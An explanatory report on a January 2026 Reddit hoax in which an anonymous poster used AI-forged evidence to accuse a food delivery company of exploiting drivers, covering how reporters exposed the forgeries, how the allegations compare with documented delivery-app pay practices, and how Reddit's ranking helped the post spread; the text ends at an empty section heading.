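# The AI-generated Reddit hoax about a food delivery company, January 2026

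## What happened between 2 and 8 January 2026

On Friday 2 January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user published a 586-word post claiming to be a software engineer at a major food delivery company. The user accused the company, without naming it, of cheating both its drivers and its customers. Tens of thousands of people upvoted the post, and a screenshot of it drew tens of millions of views on other sites. When reporters asked for proof, the user sent them a photograph of an employee badge and a supposedly internal 18-page document. Both turned out to be forgeries, and by the middle of the following week the press was covering the post as a hoax.

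None of the coverage that month identified who ran the account, Trowaway_whistleblow, or established whether it was only one person. Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, exchanged messages with the poster over two days. His article, *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, is the source of much of what is known about the poster's conduct. Elissa Welle described a shorter exchange in *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026), published by the technology news site The Verge. Alex Shultz of Hard Reset, a Substack publication, and reporters at NBC News and Business Insider also had shorter exchanges with the poster. DoorDash and Uber had the most to lose. Many commenters guessed that the unnamed company was DoorDash, while the badge pointed to Uber, which runs the delivery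 service Uber Eats.

### A confession on Reddit

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and a name that begins with "r/". The poster chose r/confession, where people own up to things. Reddit doesn't require real names, and people with something sensitive to tell often open a new account, use it once and abandon it. Reddit users call this a throwaway account, the source of the poster's (misspelled) username. A new account with no history is weak evidence either way, because a genuine whistleblower would probably have used one too.

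Readers can upvote a post, which helps determine how prominently Reddit shows it, first within the forum and then on the site's front page. The hoax post received 87,000 upvotes, according to Parmar (2026), in *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness*, an essay for Business Insider. No editor checks posts before they appear. Volunteer moderators, who each look after a single forum, do most of the policing. They set rules for what people may post there and help enforce Reddit's sitewide policy, according to The Markup's *The shadows of removed posts are hiding in plain sight on Reddit* (2021).

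The poster added atmosphere by mentioning a library's Wi-Fi, a "burner laptop" (a disposable machine that nobody can trace to its user), and a non-disclosure agreement, and closed with a line about being drunk and angry. The post's title claimed that drivers receive none of the money from two charges on the customer's bill, a "Priority Fee" and a "Driver Benefit Fee". SanDiegoVille's *A Viral Reddit Confession Has Sparked A DoorDash Boycott And Reignited Fears* (2026) reported this claim while the post was still spreading. Further down, the post made the allegation that caught on most, that a hidden "desperation score" rates how badly each driver needs money.

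Several of the allegations concern how drivers get paid. Delivery drivers generally take jobs one at a time through an app, and their income from each job comes mainly from base pay, which the company pays, and a tip from the customer. In *How DoorDash is Different*, DoorDash (2026) states that its base pay depends on time, distance and the desirability of the offer, and that drivers also receive the whole tip. The fees on the customer's bill are separate from the tip and go to the company.

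A delivery company can count tips towards a driver's guaranteed pay without the customer noticing. If the company guarantees $8 for an order and the customer tips $3, the tip saves the company $3 and the driver still takes home $8. New York's attorney general found that DoorDash had used a model of this kind between 2017 and 2019, according to The Independent's *DoorDash CEO forced to respond to viral hoax claim*. A California law new in 2026 forbids delivery platforms from offsetting base pay with tips, according to Pringle (2026) in Fortune's *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*. Readers who had followed any of this had some reason to find the post believable.

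Sources differ slightly on when the post appeared on Reddit. SanDiegoVille dates it to New Year's Day, The Verge gives 2 January, and Pringle, writing on 6 January, also places it four days earlier. On 2 January, an X user going by the name Jesse published a screenshot of it, captioned with three words of profanity. Gairola (2026), *DoorDash CEO Denies Viral Reddit Allegations*, reproduces the X post. Platformer put the screenshot's views at more than 36 million.

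### The weekend

Tony Xu, DoorDash's co-founder and chief executive, replied to the screenshot on Saturday 3 January. He repeated the profanity, wrote "This is not DoorDash", and added that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. Parmar places the reply at midnight on Sunday, but it is dated 3 January on X, and the rebuttal DoorDash published on its website that day mentions it. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, also wrote on X on 3 January that the post was not about Uber Eats and that he suspected someone had made it up, which turned out to be true of the evidence.

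According to Parmar, the poster exchanged messages with Alex Bitter of Business Insider on Friday and over the weekend. The poster would not talk by phone or give Bitter a name, even just for verification.

Newton messaged the account on Reddit on Saturday and shared his contact details for Signal, a messaging app that encrypts each message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Reporters like it for confidential sources, who can use any name and delete their accounts whenever they want. The poster wrote to Newton on Signal nine minutes later, under the name "Whistleblower".

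Newton was willing to keep the poster anonymous in print but said he needed to confirm that the poster worked at a delivery company. The poster complained that other news organisations had asked for too much personal information, then offered a staff badge with the name hidden. The picture showed an Uber Eats employee card. Newton asked for anything else that would support the allegations. The poster mentioned being afraid of getting caught but promised to look.

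On Sunday morning the poster sent Newton the 18-page document. Its title began with "AllocNet-T", and it was presented as a confidential Uber research paper on the system behind the desperation score. The poster told Newton that other reporters also had it and asked when he expected to publish. Newton asked whether any of the poster's current or former colleagues could help him understand it, and the poster answered, "Not really."

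A few years earlier, a badge and a long technical paper would have been some evidence that a source was genuine, because few people would have gone to the trouble of faking them. Generative AI, software that uses patterns learned from huge numbers of examples to produce new text, images or other material on request, has removed most of that trouble. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can write in the style of a research paper. Image generators can create a photograph or alter a real one, including any lettering in it. Google released a particularly capable image generator, Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025, and Parmar thinks that fake images have been nearly impossible to spot by eye since then. Newton estimates in Platformer that a document like the one he received takes minutes to generate and a badge takes seconds. He admits that the document fooled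 him at first because he lacked the technical background to see that its formulas and diagrams were nonsense.

Newton changed his mind because of the poster's evasions and a check on the badge. Google's AI tools put a hidden watermark in the images they make or edit, and Gemini can search an image for it. Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, and the result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. He then told the poster that he could not go on without a real name and a LinkedIn profile. "Thats ok. Bye," the poster wrote, and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

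Shultz's exchange ended similarly. He had also received a supposedly internal Uber document, and the poster deleted the account soon after he began to press on whether it was authentic, according to a Hard Reset report relayed by The Verge. An NBC News reporter told Newton that the poster had used AI to turn her genuine staff badge into the Uber Eats badge, according to TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026), a summary of a 6 January interview with Newton.

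### The exposure

Doubts had also been growing in public. Some Reddit users noticed that the poster's replies to comments were in much worse English than the post, and others questioned whether a software engineer would rely on library Wi-Fi to stay hidden. Newton wrote on Bluesky that a check had flagged the badge as AI-generated, and Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* included that message.

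The Verge published Welle's article on Monday 5 January and called the post "most likely AI-generated". Newton had published his full account by early the next morning, when Pringle cited it. Shultz, in Hard Reset, was the most definite of the three. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes him as writing that AI had generated the post, that the allegations were fabricated, and that the aim was to defame Uber Eats.

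These reports contain several findings about what was AI-generated, and some are much firmer than others.

The badge is the item most clearly shown to be fake. It carried Google's watermark, and Uber confirmed that it doesn't issue employee badges with the Uber Eats brand. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* preserves Uber's confirmation from an earlier version of The Verge's article.

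Reporters had to rely on judgement to assess the document. Newton showed it to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who pointed out mistakes and explained that companies write up their experiments in narrow papers rather than setting out plans for exploiting people and evading regulators in a single file. Business Insider ran files from the poster through AI-detection software, which rated them very likely AI-generated. Together with the forged badge from the same sender, these findings are strong evidence against the document, though of a different kind from a watermark.

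It is less certain that AI wrote the post itself. The Verge ran the text through several detection tools and chatbots, which gave mixed results, with most favouring AI. These results support saying that AI probably wrote the post, but not Shultz's flat statement that it did. Even if AI wrote it, the story could still be true. Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that an employee afraid of discovery might well ask a chatbot to reword a true account to disguise their writing style.

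The fake badge does not establish whether any delivery company does what the poster described. DoorDash and Uber denied the practices, and Grubhub, another delivery app, told Restaurant Business that the claims did not apply to it. The forgeries did discredit the poster as a witness. Only the badge and the document had tied the anonymous poster to a delivery company, and without them the poster may never have worked for one.

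### The post disappears, and the subject changes

The post was still up in r/confession, with more than 80,000 upvotes, when Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) covered the exposure. Gairola reported on the morning of Friday 9 January that the post had been deleted, but did not say when or by whom.

A Reddit post's author can delete it, or a moderator can remove it. Removal takes the post out of the forum's main feed, but The Markup found in 2021 that images and links inside removed posts remained. Neither step affects X, where the screenshot was a separate copy, and Gairola's article still displayed the X post that had carried it.

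On the morning of 6 January, Pringle led with Xu's denial and described the post's legitimacy as "up for debate", while noting that Platformer had declared it a hoax. A day later, coverage had shifted to the hoax itself. In *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, written for the news site Semafor, Jones (2026) observed that some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility before anyone checked the evidence, and expected such checks to become much harder. Newton did not think the experience had made him less likely to fall for the next hoax. Parmar was more reassured because reporters had asked for proof and caught the forgery within days, but doubted that anyone would ever find out why the poster had done it.

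## What the post claimed and what delivery apps are known to do

The evidence was forged, but some of the practices described in the post resemble things delivery companies have done. The allegations can be assessed separately using court settlements, city data and the companies' own pay rules. The post's text survives on Lemmy, a network of Reddit-like forums, where one user pasted a copy into a thread started by another, TheReturnOfPEB.

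The poster claimed to be a backend engineer, someone who works on the software that runs on a company's servers. Someone in that job could know how the company assigns orders and sets pay, but would be less likely to know what happens to the money from a particular fee. The poster also described weekly meetings where managers looked for ways to squeeze another 0.4% of margin out of "human assets", supposedly the company's database label for drivers.

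DoorDash answered five claims on its website on 3 January: the desperation score, the "human assets" label, the benefit fee, priority delivery and the tip claim. In response to the "human assets" label, it said that it calls its drivers Dashers and that all its corporate employees make deliveries too. Outsiders can't inspect a company's database, so they can't verify this denial. The post named no company and the badge was for Uber Eats, so even an accurate rebuttal from DoorDash wouldn't establish what other apps do.

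### The priority fee

According to the poster, paying $2.99 for "Priority Delivery" only changes a true-or-false setting in the order's record, and the software that matches orders with drivers ignores it. The poster also described an A/B test, an experiment in which a company gives groups of customers different versions of its service and compares the results. The company supposedly left priority orders unchanged and delayed the others by 5 to 10 minutes, so that priority would feel fast by comparison. The poster wrote that managers loved the results and that the company made millions.

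These two claims are hard to reconcile. Delaying only the non-priority orders requires some part of the software to read the priority setting. The post's account could still hold if the delay happened elsewhere in the system, before the orders reached dispatch. But then the fee would have bought something, because customers who paid $2.99 would have received their food 5 to 10 minutes sooner than those who didn't. Charging customers to avoid a delay the company had created would be nasty, but it is a different accusation from charging them for nothing.

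DoorDash replied that it has no "Priority Delivery" fee. It sells Express Delivery, and it says its assignment system puts those orders first and doesn't combine them with others. Harry Campbell, founder of the gig-driving website The Rideshare Guy, described priority delivery slightly differently to Restaurant Business. He said that when a driver carries several orders on one trip, the customer who paid the fee is guaranteed the first drop-off. The magazine reported that Campbell considered the post's version verifiably false.

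That claim is a little strong, because Campbell and DoorDash both described what the companies promise, and neither gave any delivery times. A proper check would compare orders with and without paid priority from the same restaurants at the same hours. Still, Campbell's account makes the poster's story less necessary as an explanation. If a driver is carrying three orders, one has to arrive last, and the company can sell first place in the queue without slowing anyone down on purpose. Customers who don't pay will tend to wait longer because others pay to go first.

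### The benefit fee

The poster claimed that a $1.50 charge called a "Regulatory Response Fee" or "Driver Benefits Fee" had appeared on customers' bills after recent labour laws passed. According to the post, the wording makes customers feel that they are helping the driver, but the money goes into a "corporate slush fund" for lobbying against drivers' unions. The poster wrote that the fee goes to an internal cost centre (a unit or category used to track spending) for "Policy Defense".

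One of the two names weakens the claim about wording, since few customers would think a "Regulatory Response Fee" helps drivers. DoorDash confirmed that it sometimes charges a fee by that name in places where local rules are expensive to follow. It said that the fee helps pay for compliance, that customers see it before they check out, and that the company has removed more than 80 of these fees as rules changed. DoorDash denied charging a "Driver Benefit Fee" and denied having a "Policy Defense Center", which isn't quite what the poster had alleged.

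In one documented case, Chicago capped the commissions that delivery apps could charge restaurants at 15% during the pandemic, and DoorDash added a $1.50 "Chicago Fee" to orders there in response, according to Channick's *DoorDash to pay $18M to settle Chicago lawsuit*. The fee was the company's own charge, as Axios' *DoorDash settles lawsuit with Chicago for $18 million* (2025) pointed out, though its name could pass for a tax. Chicago sued in 2021 over the fee and several other practices. DoorDash settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing and said it had already dropped the fee. About half of the $18 million is for restaurants that DoorDash had listed without their consent, and $4 million is for customers, in the form of credits.

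The Chicago case shows that a delivery company has passed the cost of a regulation on to customers under a misleading name, but not that the money went to lobbyists. Delivery companies do spend money fighting labour rules. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart sponsored a successful California ballot measure in 2020 that exempted their drivers from the state's minimum wage and hours protections, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*. The measure instead guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time after a job comes in, so they aren't paid while waiting for one.

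A company can pay its lawyers and lobbyists out of general revenue without a slush fund, so in a loose sense every charge on the bill, including the price of delivery, helps fund lobbying. The poster made the stronger claim that the company earmarks this fee for that purpose. Only the company's accounts could confirm that, and nobody has produced them.

In a worse episode, Uber once had a secret tool, Greyball, for hiding its activities from regulators and law enforcement. Platformer mentioned Greyball as part of the real history that the post drew on. The post didn't refer to it, but the AllocNet-T document used the name for a supposed present-day system. Greyball makes it easier to believe that a company of this kind would deceive officials, but it isn't evidence of where a $1.50 fee goes.

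### Tips and base pay

The poster called the next scheme "Tip Theft 2.0". The poster said the company could no longer take tips outright because it "got sued for that", so its software predicted how much each customer would tip and adjusted base pay accordingly. The company would offer a driver only $2 of base pay if the customer would probably tip $10, but $8 if the customer would probably tip nothing, just to get the food moving.

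If both predictions are right, the driver makes $12 from the generous customer ($2 plus the $10 tip) and $8 from the other. The generous customer's $10 tip therefore makes the driver only $4 better off, and the other $6 replaces money the company would have paid. The driver still receives the whole tip, so a company could run this scheme and truthfully advertise that drivers keep 100% of tips. If a customer who usually tips $10 tips nothing this time, the prediction is wrong and the driver bears the loss, making only $2.

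The claim that the company predicted tips is odd, because outside New York City, Uber Eats and DoorDash let customers tip at checkout, before the food arrives. A company that wanted to cut base pay for well-tipped orders could often just look at the tip. Prediction would make sense as legal cover, or for customers who tip afterwards, but the poster didn't explain why the company used it.

DoorDash's earlier pay model, which counted tips towards a guaranteed amount, was simpler and, for most tips, harsher. New York State alleged that DoorDash always put in at least $1, according to Restaurant Dive, a trade news site. So for an order with a $10 guarantee, the company paid $1 or $10 minus the tip, whichever was larger, and the first $9 of any tip did not increase the driver's pay.

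New Yorkers placed more than 11 million orders while DoorDash used this model, from May 2017 to September 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025). In February 2025, DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, expected about 63,000 workers to benefit. She called the model "a bait-and-switch", according to Courthouse News' *DoorDash to pay $16.75 million over stolen tips from delivery drivers* (2025). Her office said that customers saw a message at checkout promising drivers 100% of the tip, while the explanation of how DoorDash used tips was in online documents that few would find. DoorDash did not admit the findings and said it had retired the model in 2019 and believed it had described drivers' pay properly at the time.

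Illinois reached a similar settlement, for $11.25 million and more than 79,000 workers. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul also said that DoorDash could contribute as little as $1. DoorDash dropped the model under public pressure. Its chief executive, Tony Xu, conceded in July 2019 that the model "didn't strike the right balance", and the company raised its contribution to between $2 and $10 per delivery, as Fortune (2019) reported.

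The closest match for the poster's scheme comes from Amazon Flex, a service in which drivers use their own cars to deliver Amazon orders, which once included restaurant meals. Amazon promised drivers at least $18 an hour plus all their tips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Amazon secretly began lowering its own share in late 2016. The FTC's *In the Matter of Amazon.com, Inc., and Amazon Logistics, Inc* describes an algorithm that set a "base rate" for each location using data about average tips in the area. If the rate was $12 and the customer tipped $6, a driver with an $18 minimum received only $18, and Amazon saved $6. The app showed drivers only the combined figure, so they couldn't tell how much the customer had tipped. Amazon employees called the arrangement a "reputation tinderbox" in internal emails. Amazon changed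 it in August 2019, after learning of the investigation, and later paid $61.7 million to settle the case, the full amount the FTC said it had withheld.

Applying each rule to the same $10 tip makes them easier to compare. The last row uses $5 of base pay as an example.

| Pay rule | Company pays, no tip | Company pays, $10 tip | Driver gets, no tip | Driver gets, $10 tip | Driver's gain from the tip |
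|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post's allegation | $8 | $2 | $8 | $12 | $4 |
| DoorDash 2017–2019, $10 guarantee | $10 | $1 | $10 | $11 | $1 |
| Amazon Flex 2016–2019, $18 for one hour | $18 | $12 | $18 | $22 | $4 |
| DoorDash's stated rule today | $5 | $5 | $5 | $15 | $10 |

With these numbers, the poster's scheme and Amazon's split the tip identically. Amazon's algorithm also used expected tips to reduce what the company paid, but it relied on averages for an area, while the poster described predictions about individual customers. Unlike the poster's scheme, Amazon's protected drivers from bad estimates by guaranteeing them a minimum.

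DoorDash says that nothing like this happens on its platform now. In its rebuttal, the company lists time, distance and desirability as the only factors in base pay and says that the calculation ignores the customer's tip. That list should also rule out the use of a predicted tip, unless the prediction is part of "desirability". DoorDash's *How Is Your Dasher Paid?* explains that offers "less popular with Dashers" carry higher base pay. This could unintentionally produce a mild version of the pattern. If drivers can tell that an order has no tip, more of them will decline it, and its base pay will rise because it is unpopular. No published data show whether this happens. A driver who noticed the pattern would have trouble telling it apart from the poster's scheme.

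DoorDash would also be taking a large legal risk if it lowered base pay because of an expected tip. The Illinois settlement requires the company to calculate its contribution to pay without considering customers' tips, and the New York settlement has a similar term.

The Regulatory Response Fee and the line about having been sued both fit DoorDash well, but DoorDash says "Priority Delivery" and "Driver Benefit Fee" do not. The poster then sent reporters an Uber Eats badge. A real employee might blend details from several companies to avoid discovery, but someone who had put the story together from old news would also blend them.

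### New York's tip button

The best recent data on tips concern where the app asks for them, a much simpler matter than prediction. New York City began enforcing a minimum pay rate for restaurant delivery workers on 4 December 2023. The same week, Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped offering New Yorkers a tip option at checkout. Customers could tip only after checkout, through a separate process that the city considered easy to miss.

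Apps have to send the city monthly data, which gave officials a record of tips before and after the change. *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*, published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026, analyses figures from July 2023 to June 2025. The average tip on the two apps had slipped from $3.71 to $3.66 per delivery. Within one week it dropped 75% to $0.93, and it later reached $0.76. The average tip on apps that still asked at checkout was $2.17.

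The department estimated that workers had lost $554 million in tips, or about $5,800 a year each at the current rate. A rough calculation gives a similar total. The city counted between 2.6 million and 3.3 million deliveries a week across all restaurant apps. If Uber Eats and DoorDash handled 2.5 million of those each week, and workers lost $2.73 in tips on each one, the loss over the 82 weeks from the change to the end of June 2025 would be about $560 million.

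Drivers' hourly pay, not counting tips, also rose that December, from $5.05 to $21.04 under the new rules, and the two companies raised their fees, according to Restaurant Business. Customers who were paying more, and who had heard that drivers were earning more, might have tipped less even without the change to the tip button. The other apps offer a comparison because the minimum pay rate applied to them too, and the department reported that their tips held steady.

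Restaurant Business said the move was meant to soften the "sticker shock" of the higher fees. Customers see a smaller total at checkout if they tip later. When the city passed a law to bring tipping back to checkout, DoorDash and Uber sued in December 2025 to block it.

The law took effect on 26 January 2026 anyway. Apps must now let customers tip before or during checkout, with a custom amount and at least one suggestion of 10% or more. In July, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reported in *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026) that the average tip had nearly doubled, from $1.18 in the four weeks before the change to $2.29 in the four weeks after. By late July, workers had earned an extra $104 million. Customers were still placing 3.3 million orders a week, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged them from ordering. The $1.18 average isn't directly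 comparable with the earlier $0.76, which covered only Uber Eats and DoorDash and data up to June 2025.

Tips fell when the apps removed the tipping option from checkout and rose when they restored it, which is strong evidence that the design mattered. Tips haven't fully recovered. In January the department estimated that workers would gain $390 million a year if the apps gave New Yorkers the same tipping options as everyone else, but the actual pace is $184 million a year. The department blames the suggested amounts, which have at times been lower in New York than elsewhere.

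None of this confirms the poster's claim. In the scheme the poster described, the company keeps $6 of a $10 tip. Drivers in New York also lost money, but the customer kept the missing $2.73, and the companies benefited only indirectly, from a bill that looked smaller.

### The desperation score

The poster gave the desperation score as the main reason for quitting. The software supposedly tracks how drivers respond to offers. If a driver usually logs on at 10 p.m. and instantly accepts every $3 order, the system tags them "High Desperation" and stops showing them well-paid orders, on the reasoning that there is no need to pay them $15 for a run if $6 would be enough. The post said the good tips go to "casual" drivers instead, to hook them.

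That reasoning doesn't match the mechanism. Hiding a $15 order from a desperate driver saves the company nothing if a casual driver then delivers it for $15. To save money, the company would have to offer the desperate driver the same order for $6. The poster conflated steering good orders to other drivers with setting a personal price for each driver. Also, if base pay tops out at around $8, as in the poster's tip example, at least $7 of a $15 order is the customer's tip, which goes to whoever makes the delivery. Steering might still benefit the company over time by keeping casual drivers from leaving, as the poster hinted, but that isn't the reason the post attributed to the managers.

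DoorDash wrote that it does not use "something like" a desperation score and never would. It added that it doesn't track how much cash drivers have, but the poster hadn't alleged that. The supposed score inferred need from drivers' behaviour. DoorDash also said that drivers who accept more offers typically earn more over a session. That is probably true, but drivers who do more jobs can earn more in total even if each job pays less.

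DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* openly promises "Platinum" drivers priority access to high-paying orders, and punctuality and accuracy are among the biggest factors in drivers' ratings. So DoorDash does score drivers and use the result to allocate well-paid work, but it rewards good service, whereas the poster's system would penalize drivers for needing money. DoorDash is also introducing a tool that lets drivers set a weekly earnings target, with suggestions based on their past work. The target directly records how much a driver wants to earn, but DoorDash says the tool doesn't affect the offers a driver receives.

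The poster alleged that pay or offers depend on the individual driver, and specifically on signs of financial need. Some algorithmic pay depends only on the job and the market, so any nearby driver would get the same offer. Evidence that software sets pay, or even that it has lowered it, therefore doesn't by itself support the poster's narrower claim. Research on algorithmic pay also mostly concerns Uber and Lyft's passenger rides rather than food delivery.

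Veena Dubal, a law professor, gave the narrower practice its best-known name in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). She argues that companies use the data they collect about workers to pay them different rates for much the same work. She drew on several years of ethnographic research among on-demand workers who were organising for better conditions. Ethnography is a good way to learn how unpredictable pay affects people and how they make sense of it, but it can't reveal what the software takes into account.

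Drivers' own accounts also can't establish why their pay changed. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's brief, which Dubal co-wrote, describes Nicole, who drove for Lyft on Saturdays until she had made the $200 she needed for her mortgage. Within two months, the target took longer to reach, and her earnings for a shift had dropped by as much as $50. They fell by another $50 over the next year. Lyft's software may have learned that she would keep driving until she made her $200, but pay may have been falling for everyone, or more people may have started driving on Saturday mornings.

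In the Lemmy thread, a former rideshare driver claimed to have earned twice as much as others, in a third of the driving time, by waiting for better jobs. That is consistent with a desperation score, but turning down bad jobs would raise a driver's pay per hour of driving even without one. Other drivers suspect that the app slows down offers to people who decline low fares, which is roughly the reverse of what the poster described. Uber disputes this, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

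Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 US states and surveyed 127 in Texas. It concluded that six of the seven companies it examined, including DoorDash and Uber, set pay with opaque and frequently changing algorithms. The Texas workers made an average of $16.90 an hour with tips, which fell to $5.12 after expenses and the benefits an employer would often cover. Three-quarters had struggled to pay for housing in the past year. The survey was small and covered one state. It suggests that many drivers are desperate for money, but it doesn't show that anyone is scoring them on their desperation. Lyft replied to Human Rights Watch by stressing flexibility, and Amazon supplied clarifications. The other companies, including DoorDash and Uber, did not reply.

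*Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) reports an estimate by the British non-profit Worker Info Exchange that Uber drivers in Britain lost £1.2 billion in the year to March 2025 because of the company's "dynamic pay". The group also worked with Oxford University on a study in which many drivers earned "substantially less" per hour in real terms after Uber introduced dynamic pay, while Uber kept a larger share of fares, according to The Rideshare Guy. Worker Info Exchange is threatening to sue Uber for training its algorithms on drivers' personal data without proper consent, so it has an interest in showing a large loss. A fall in average pay could also come from an equal cut for all drivers.

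In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026), Jyotsana Kala, a PhD candidate in economics at the University of California, Irvine, studied American drivers during Uber's move to algorithmic pay in 2022. The change reached different places at different times, so Kala could compare drivers already on the new system with drivers still on the old one. This helps separate the effect of the new system from other changes that year. Kala found that average earnings per trip fell significantly and that pay became more personalised, which increased inequality between drivers. The new system also matched drivers with passengers more efficiently.

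This is evidence that algorithmic pay can treat drivers differently, and it makes the poster's general account less far-fetched. But it concerns rides rather than meals, and pay can be personalised in many ways that don't involve a hidden rating of who needs money most.

Others have gone further by inference. For the Washington Center brief, Dubal and her co-author reviewed 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers and judged 20 of them highly likely to enable what they call surveillance pay, in industries such as health care and retail. They assessed the products, not workers' payslips. Nearly six months after the hoax, Sheera cited this brief and stated as fact, without enough evidence, that American gig workers' pay depends on algorithms' estimates of how desperate they are.

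Uber has denied the central point, telling NPR in reply to Dubal that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and that factors such as acceptance rate and total earnings play no part, according to WFDD (2023), a public radio station. On its website, Uber also promises not to let ratings or individual traits determine the work it offers. In its *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), the company promises not to use personal data to set an individual customer's price, but a footnote limits that promise to consumer-facing services. The pages on drivers' pay mention traffic, routes and demand, but contain no matching promise. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, mentioned drivers' "behavioural patterns" on a call about the company's finances. Some took this as an admission that behaviour affects pay, which Khosrowshahi denied, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies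 pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*.

Some California drivers have tried a more direct test by comparing what the apps offered them, and they found different pay for the same work, the Washington Center brief reports. That difference could have causes unrelated to a driver's need. Uber told NPR, for instance, that it pays drivers of electric vehicles a $1 bonus per ride. To find a desperation score, researchers would have to match the companies' records of the work drivers accepted and refused with their records of every offer those drivers later received, including the ones they turned down.

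## How the post reached millions of people

The post came from a brand-new account, but the delivery companies' record made it believable. Reddit users first voted it onto the site's front page, and a screenshot on X then reached many more people. News sites picked it up over the next few days, some of them after other reporters had shown that the evidence was fake.

### The audience figures

Engadget reported that the post had more than 80,000 upvotes, Platformer 86,000, Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* more than 87,000 and The Verge nearly 90,000. The counts probably differ because the reporters checked at different times. Axios also reported roughly 5,000 comments, and Platformer reported that users had given the poster more than 1,000 pieces of Reddit gold, an award that the recipient can spend on premium features.

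Dataconomy (2026) reported that the screenshot received 208,000 likes on X and 36.8 million impressions "across platforms". TechCrunch, a technology news site, attributed all 36.8 million to X. TechCrunch's figure is more likely to be right, since Platformer and Axios both reported more than 36 million views on X alone.

None of these figures measures how many people believed the post. An impression is one display on a screen, so a person who scrolled past the screenshot three times could add three impressions without reading it. X users liked it about once for every 177 impressions. People also like and upvote stories they merely enjoy or want others to look into. The comments include some from the poster and some from people calling the post a fake. Casey Newton, the reporter who debunked the post, also came across it while browsing Reddit.

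Jones wrote that hundreds of thousands of users had engaged with the content. The likes and upvotes total about 295,000, which fits that description, although anyone who voted on both sites is counted twice. This total is a better guide to how many people reacted than the 36.8 million figure, but only a survey could show how many were convinced. The post's upvotes were few relative to Reddit's 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), with about one upvote for every 1,400 users.

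### How votes move a post up the page

Reddit used to publish its code, including the "hot" formula that ranked posts. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, reduces it to:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

Here, t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. The post with the highest score goes first. The logarithm rises by one each time the net votes multiply by ten, so going from 10 votes to 100 helps a post as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The second part is one point higher for a post made 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later.

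Suppose one user posts at 8 a.m. and collects 10,000 net votes, and another posts at 8:30 p.m. the same day and collects 1,000. The morning post gets 4 points for its votes and the evening post gets 3. But the evening post gains one point for being 12.5 hours newer, which is enough to offset a tenfold lead in votes, so the two posts tie.

Under this formula, newer posts start with higher scores, so an older post drops in the ranking even though its own score doesn't fall with age. The hoax's 87,000 votes would have added about 4.94 points to its score, and a new post with a single vote would have matched it about 62 hours, or a little over two and a half days, after the hoax appeared. The Verge published its exposure of the hoax on Monday 5 January, three days after the date it gives for the post. If Reddit had still been using the old formula, the post would have lost its place near the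 top around the time readers could first learn that its evidence was forged.

The logarithm also means that the first few votes raise a post's rank far more than later ones. A post with 20 net votes ranks level with a post that has one vote and is 16 hours newer. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points to a seller offering upvotes at $0.02 each, so 20 would cost 40 cents and all 87,000 would cost $1,740. Reddit revokes close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). Neither Platformer nor The Verge reported any sign that someone had bought votes for the hoax, and a story this inflammatory may have spread without them.

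Miller found another weakness in the formula that helps divisive posts. It subtracts downvotes from upvotes but ignores the proportion of voters who liked the post. A post with 1,500 upvotes and 500 downvotes has 1,000 net votes, so it ranks above a post of the same age with 900 upvotes and no downvotes, even though a quarter of voters disliked the first post.

Reddit now discloses less about how it ranks posts. The older version of its "Best" setting, which orders the posts in a user's home feed, used factors including upvotes, downvotes, the age of the post and how much time the user had spent in each community, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. On mobile, Reddit replaced it with a machine-learning system that personalises the order. The statement doesn't give the weight of each factor, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above for a post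 from 2026.

*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) audited r/popular, the feed where Reddit collects trending posts from across the site. The researchers gathered about 10,000 posts from snapshots of the feed taken over 11 months. Recent comments helped a post climb and stay on the feed longer. Activity was sharply lower on posts below rank 80, so a post that slips down the feed can lose much of its audience.

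Comments calling a post fake still count as recent comments. The audit didn't cover this thread, but its main finding suggests that arguments about whether the poster was lying may have helped keep the post visible to other users.

### What the screenshot left out

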